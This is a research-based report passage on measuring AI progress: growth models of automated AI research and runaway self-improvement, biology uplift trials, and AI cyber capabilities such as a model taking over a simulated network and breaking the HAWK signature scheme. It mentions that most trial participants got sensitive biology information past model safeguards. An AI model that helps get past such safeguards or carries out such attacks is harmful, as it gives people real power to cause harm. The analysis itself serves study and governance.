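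Test scores did not bend in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have noted that OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the ECI and a similar index, MCI, do not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Loss also leaves out a large part of how companies improve their models, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss alone would not have shown the jump that Epoch found.

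### Scales without a natural unit

These judgments about trend lines all assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. That is true for plutonium, which can be measured in kilograms, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Researchers can usually tell which of two models is better at a task, but they can't measure the difference on a scale with equal steps. A ten-point gain may therefore represent more progress at one part of a benchmark's scale than at another.

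In Epoch's index of mathematics tests, the distances between models' scores depend on an assumed formula. It treats a model's chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. On a standard question, going from 50% to 73% then counts as one unit of ability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. Those gains are equal only because of the formula. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A different curve could fit the same answers about as well but change the distances between models, and therefore the shape of the trend.

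Time horizons are measured in real units, hours, but the hours describe the tasks, and capability may not be proportional to them. If it is, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, was larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is about one and a quarter doublings, roughly what the previous model might have added. METR and Epoch prefer the logarithmic axis because it makes the trend nearly straight, so the straightness is partly a result of that choice. A straight trend is convenient for forecasting, but it doesn't prove that the logarithmic scale is the true one.

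Researchers also write new benchmarks when models have mastered the old ones, and many recent ones cover mathematics, code and long chains of reasoning. If the new tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach them. This could account for part of the 2024 bend. It could also affect several indices at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But it can't easily explain why the trend for one company's models would bend a year after its rival's on the same index.

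Loss is measured in a proper unit on a fixed test, so most of these objections don't apply to it. Its weakness is that nobody wants low loss for its own sake, as GPT-4o and o3 show.

Changing the scale of the axis does not change the order in which AI models passed a given test, or the dates. The bargaining models also depend on this timing, since a step change depends on how far power shifts before rivals can respond. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost zero to almost 100% in 14 months, while the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. Solving hard mathematics problems does not give a state a weapon, and a rival whose own models were improving at the same speed would have less to fear. But if a capability with real military value rose as fast, a government that started responding when the first scores appeared would have about a year to finish.

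## Automated AI research: growth models and observed speed-up

A year's warning would shrink further if AI systems did the research that improves AI. At present a company that wants to move faster has to hire more researchers or buy more chips, which its rivals can usually see. With automated researchers it could move faster on the chips it already owned, because each improvement in its software would give it more or better researchers to find the next one. Whether this loop would keep accelerating or slow down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

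### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones described research across whole economies with a simple growth model in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the same model for AI. A common form is

dA/dt = k × R^a × A^(1 − b).

A is the quality of AI software, or how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

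Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × R^a / A^b. If effort stays the same, growth slows as the software improves, because the easy gains run out. While people do the research, a company can keep growth steady only if it keeps adding effort. Each doubling of effort then brings a/b doublings of software quality.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice the effort, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − b). If a is larger than b, growth speeds up as the software improves. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before.

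The table shows how many months the software needs to reach a given quality if the first doubling takes six months.

| Software quality | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 10.2 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 8 times | 13.2 | 18 | 19.3 |
| 32 times | 16.9 | 30 | 34.6 |
| 1,024 times | 19.8 | 60 | 83.6 |

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the infinite series 6 + 4.2 + 3 + … adds up to about 20 months, at which point the software would be infinitely good. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing.

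Neither curve has a break in it, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart early on. After a year, the software is 5.8 times as good as at the start in the first case and 3.8 times as good in the second. After 18 months, it is 68 times as good in the first case and 7 times as good in the second.

Software progress cannot become infinite, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs. One of them must be the best, and progress has to slow as software approaches it. But Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, whereas the largest AI training runs were already using close to 10^26. If software could learn as efficiently as people, it would need only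 about a hundredth of that computation.

Companies also need time to train each new model. Eth and Davidson show that this would delay the acceleration but not necessarily stop it. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. But a company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for improving the models.

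### Is a larger than b?

Researchers can estimate the ratio a/b, usually called r, before anyone automates research, by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of human effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields. The central figures are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image-recognition estimate, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI.

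These figures mostly cover efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise them to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for better fine-tuning and for models that do new things. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and an automated project might not get more of it. They put the chance of a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, if social factors don't slow progress. The adjustments are about as large as the estimates, so the result depends as much on judgement as on data.

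In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate how far such an acceleration would go. Their median for r is 1.2, and they lower it with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the initial efficiency. They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

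Most of the speed in a typical run of this model probably comes from the speed-up it assumes at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, would immediately make software improve about eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this alone would produce four years of AI progress in one year. By comparison, an r of 1.2 shortens each doubling by at most 11%. AI could therefore advance very fast even if r were slightly below 1, and a company could pull far ahead without runaway acceleration.

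### Experiments and computing power

The main objection to these models is that researchers can't improve software by thinking alone. They also need to run experiments, which require chips. Davidson and Houlden account for this by treating effort as a product of thinking and experiments, which reduces a. In the worked example, if thinking and experiments mattered equally, a would fall from 1 to 0.5, which equals b, so every doubling would take six months and growth would never accelerate.

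The problem is worse if thinking can't replace experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily a company can replace one input with another. When it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and growth accelerates under the same condition as before, a greater than b. When it is below 1, even an unlimited supply of automated researchers adds only limited research effort. Growth then accelerates only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

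Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' work from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measured with raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, which made a full-sized experiment more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead count experiments close to the size of the best models, the elasticity is −0.10, in practice zero, which means that extra thinking adds almost nothing without more experiments.

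We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true share changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why automated researchers might make progress despite a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can often predict the result of a large run from small ones. They can also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on prompts and tools, which takes little computing power.

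Small experiments may be less useful than this suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for pretraining, the long first stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the past progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power and would stop without it. But developers may have found methods that suit large models simply because they were building large models. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for other improvements and found them.

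### A test with current numbers

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points each time algorithms become twice as efficient. They assume that software quality and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. For growth to accelerate, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15%.

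For comparison, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, whereas early 2025 studies had shown no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required about an elevenfold gain, so by these estimates AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

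The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency now improves tenfold a year. If research effort has still been tripling, this roughly doubles r and lowers the required gain to about 7% a point, which the observed 9% would exceed. However, the 9% may be too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and their own output is only part of research effort, which also includes experiments. But the 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of them, calls the calibration a very loose first draft and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

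### The last tasks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how the unautomated part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share f of the working time and does them s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Even if AI does 90% of the work instantly, people still have to do the other 10%, so the job can't go more than ten times as fast.

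| Share of work automated | AI ten times as fast as people | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit from human work |

In the right-hand column, going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten again, and automating the last 1% removes the limit. The last tasks matter much less if AI is only ten times as fast as people. Going from 99% to 100% then raises the speed from 9.2 to 10, a barely noticeable change. Full automation would therefore increase the speed dramatically only if AI were already far faster than the people doing the remaining tasks.

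Under the law, the speed-up from automating a task depends on the share of working time the task takes. If a researcher spends three hours in ten writing code, having AI write all of it instantly makes that person only about 1.4 times as productive. The law also treats the job as fixed, but people can drop steps that need a human or try projects that used to be too expensive. Bottlenecks can move too. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of AI's role in the company's own research, reports that human review began to hold up the work once AI was writing most of the code, and the company added an automated reviewer.

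Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the software. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing power to zero, training would still need half the original total. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates on the parts AI is good at and then stalls on the rest.

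### What AI companies report

Anthropic published its account on 4 June 2026. The most solid figures in it come from the company's code records. By May, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Both figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

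The fourfold gain in output is self-reported. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey, described by Cunningham and colleagues, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

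Controlled evidence is scarcer and older. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. The trial used tools from early 2025, before agents could work for hours alone, so it can't refute claims about 2026. But it is a reason not to treat a feeling of speed as a measurement. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, lists two later attempts to estimate the effect by other means. In February 2026 Amy Deng studied 5,305 records of METR's own staff working with Claude to see whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains. In July Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold figure to argue that coding agents alone had plausibly made its researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa's estimate depends on standard economic assumptions, and nobody has measured the gain directly.

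Anthropic also reports a test of research skill in which it asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* misreports the Mythos Preview result as Claude running its own code 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the original program left and does not describe real training.

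Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had done badly. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

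Anthropic's most ambitious example is a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose only the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

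OpenAI's main figure measures how much its staff use AI. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI considers the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much they have helped its research.

| Evidence | How obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code added by Anthropic and written by Claude | Company records | More than 80% |
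| Code added per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | Company records | 8 times |
| Output of Anthropic's research staff | Self-report | About 4 times |
| Productivity of technical workers | Self-report | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity of open-source developers, early 2025 | Controlled trial | Reduced |

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI is making research much faster, more discoveries should eventually appear. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note, examines public records for signs of how much discovery has accelerated. The clearest change is in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's count was running at about two and a half times the previous year's rate. Some of the additional vulnerabilities were minor, and the number that attackers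 used grew much more slowly.

In mathematics, METR saw a likely acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, and AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. That count predates November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The growth equation, however, concerns better algorithms, and METR found no clear change in their rate of improvement. It followed seven series, including a chess engine, a file-compression prize and two public contests to train small AI models as quickly as possible. AI had contributed to both training contests and cut the record time in one by about 23%, but that gain is not unusually large for that contest. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because a separate group had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best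 known result for all five optimisation problems it tried.

AI companies may be making such discoveries and keeping them secret. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, and Anthropic has restricted how much its public models will help others build frontier AI systems. People may also have spent far more money on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to find better algorithms. Either explanation would make the public record a poor guide to what is happening inside the companies, where a runaway would begin.

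Trends in the capability of finished models are also hard to attribute to a cause. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 began before coding agents were widely used, so automated research can't have caused it. METR thinks AI's help probably explains most of the more recent speed-up, but neither test scores nor OpenAI's pretraining loss can confirm the cause.

### What recursive self-improvement means

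People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they mean different things by it. METR's note on the economics of recursive self-improvement finds that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for a process that runs without people. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that this has not happened yet. In the first sense, recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time.

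In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Most such distinctions would class a company as routine if its engineers used AI to write training code, but not if its AI chose the experiments, trained its successor and handed the next round of research to it. Most of what Anthropic describes falls between these two cases, with AI doing much of the work and people choosing the problems.

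Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and instead define three conditions. Research is automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ people. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress speeds up without more people or chips from outside. An intelligence explosion is growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If b is larger than a in the growth equation, full automation gives a burst of progress that fades, not an explosion. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

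### An event or a slope

The point at which growth becomes self-sustaining need not coincide with any particular level of capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this point using a number like the reproduction number of a disease. If an improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger improvement in the next, the number is above 1 and the gains build on each other, but if it leads to a smaller one, the number is below 1 and the gains fade. A disease's number can pass 1 while there are still few cases, and an AI company's could likewise pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because of a large purchase of chips.

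Full automation would probably arrive gradually too. Different research tasks are becoming automatic at different times, and the first AI able to do all of them might be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that it would need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only the work of a few thousand experts, until better software reduced the computation needed over months or a few years. Companies might also keep people to check results even after AI could do the research without them.

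Forecasters expect this to take years, though they have answered different questions. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In Kwa's simple model, AI research reaches 99% automation in about 2032.

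Even without a threshold, progress can be too fast for rivals to keep up. Suppose two companies follow the accelerating path in the worked example, one six months behind the other. When the leader has been on it for a year, its software is about three times as good as its rival's. Six months later it is nearly twelve times as good, although the rival is still only six months behind. On the path that fades, the leader's software stays a little under twice as good throughout. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on whether a exceeds b.

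Better software does not automatically bring military or economic power. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway progress could come first in "narrow" abilities that computers can check, such as optimising code, while work that depends on judgement or the physical world improves more slowly. Anthropic makes a similar point about drug trials, where cleverer researchers would still have to wait decades to learn the effects of decades of use. A lead confined to algorithms would matter less to a rival government than one that extended to cyberattacks, where METR's discovery data already show a sharp rise.

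To spot this kind of step, inspectors would need the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Inspectors could track these over time, as they track enriched uranium. Companies and lawmakers that set thresholds for automated research need much the same figures. For now, almost all of this data exists only inside the companies.

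## Weapons uplift: controlled trials and real attacks

AI could give people new power to do harm long before any company automates its research. If a model helps a group carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed, the group has crossed a threshold, even if the model's test scores rose smoothly. Researchers can look for this kind of threshold by giving some people an AI model, withholding it from others and comparing how often each group succeeds.

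### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually recruit people with little experience of the task and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI, while the other has only ordinary tools, typically the internet with AI features blocked. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be about equally talented, so a large difference in success is probably due to the AI.

The usual measure of uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. This ratio alone is a poor guide to danger. If AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 5 in 1,000, the ratio is 5, but only 4 more attempts per 1,000 succeed. If AI raises the rate from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 200 more attempts per 1,000 succeed.

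The ratio also depends on what people have to do. In a written test, they answer questions or draft a plan, while in a laboratory they have to carry the plan out, notice when something goes wrong and recover. A complete weapons project also requires them to find materials and premises, join the steps together and avoid the police. Nobody can ethically run a trial of the whole project, so researchers infer its chances of success from trials of the parts. A novice with a perfect plan may still ruin the experiment, so a large gain in a written test can shrink in the laboratory. But a trial that ends after a few weeks counts some people as failures who would have succeeded with more time.

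### What the biological trials found

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first saw one beat biologists with doctorates on its written biology questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could draw on this knowledge. They gave 57 people eight sets of written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI, who could choose among several models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure comes from a statistical model that pools the tests, rather than from a simple average of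 the raw scores. The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold.

Experts had also taken four of the tests, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices were making the answers worse. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

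Other tests on paper also found gains from AI. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials since 2023, lists a gain of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with only eight and ten participants, that found no clear effect.

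Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks. Together, the tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

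Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to a quarter. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The forecasters it consulted had expected 27% and 12%. The work proved so hard that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

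AI did help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. They also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely.

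| Trial | Participants | Work | AI models | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | Claude | No evidence of a gain |
| Pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | A reasoning model | Better, but too few people to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Written and computer tasks | Several from 2025 | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, three central tasks | 153 | Laboratory | Several from mid-2025 | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24–2.62) |
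| The same trial, typical single task | 153 | Laboratory | Several from mid-2025 | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74–2.62) |

The usual explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. Some of the trial's evidence supports this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI the most did no better at cell culture than those who used it little.

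But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine molecular cloning, the one task in which the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right combination of materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

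If all 60 people who reached this stage had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right answer despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models' errors explain a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those errors.

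In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The Active Site trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult to learn without a teacher. But fewer than one in ten of them completed all three central tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

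### Why one trial cannot date a crossing

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February, when companies had already released newer models. Even during the trial, participants gained access to two new models. If a repeat in February 2027 found a large effect, researchers would know only that AI had crossed the threshold sometime in the previous 18 months. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, recommends trials about every six months. That would narrow the range, but nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them.

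The answer also depends on the comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with the company's Beam model and others with Kimi K3, which was already available. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with an available one is a sensible way to measure what one more release would add, but it can miss a cumulative increase. If ten successive models each made success 20% more likely than the last, together they would raise the success rate about sixfold, though no single comparison would look alarming. Small steps add up this way in salami tactics too, but here nobody has to plan them.

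Novices' poor manual skills may also stop being an obstacle. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. If automated laboratories became widely available, a person who failed in 2025 might succeed without becoming more skilled.

Even a clear jump in a trial would not mean an equal jump in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold gain in a repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Attackers also need a motive and materials, and some already have the skills.

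### Claude Mythos Preview

Cyberattacks are easier to test because they take place on computers and the model can carry them out itself. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software and thought it posed extraordinary risks. When the company announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

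AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at this level before April 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Mythos Preview with creating the most powerful cyber weapon in history, which is a broader claim than independent tests support.

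AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. An increase of about a third in the average number of steps was enough for the model to sometimes finish the attack. However, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

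About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished this attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts. Someone tracking only new model releases would have missed this improvement.

AISI compared these results with its own trend in the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI could not tell if this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Its test was also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time,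 even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process on each.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a different method and reached a similar result. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that organisations received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable because they looked at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had nearly mastered.

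Independent evaluators found Mythos Preview above the earlier trend, at least in exploiting flaws. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI equaled about four months of progress at the earlier pace, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to discover flaws. Serious flaws reported across 21 major organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

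### When defenders have the same model

The people who repair software can use the same models as attackers, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is repaired. Suppose an old model can find 20 undiscovered flaws in a program and a new one can find 60. If attackers get the new model first, they have three times as many flaws to exploit. If the program's owners get it first and repair 90% of the flaws it finds, attackers who later use the same model will find only six, fewer than they could have found with the old one before the repairs.

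That result depends on owners writing the repairs and users installing them before attackers catch up. Epoch AI expects that if companies made models like Mythos widely available, people would have to repair flaws much faster than they do now to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

In the case of HAWK, the defence won because the attack was discovered early. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a program. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128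 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run, which a criminal group or a small company could afford. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack threatened no one. If a government had secretly found the attack after banks and software companies adopted HAWK, it might have been able to forge signatures until someone else noticed the flaw.

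The HAWK result is a single success with no comparison group. The cost excludes the researcher's expertise and any failed attempts on other methods, so a novice with $100,000 could not count on repeating it. But experts had a fair chance to find the weakness first and did not find it in two years of review.

Defending against a biological attack takes longer than defending against a cyberattack, because governments need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, while a software company can send its users a fix overnight. Finding a way to make a virus more dangerous also doesn't in itself protect anyone, whereas finding a weakness in a computer system helps its owner to remove it.

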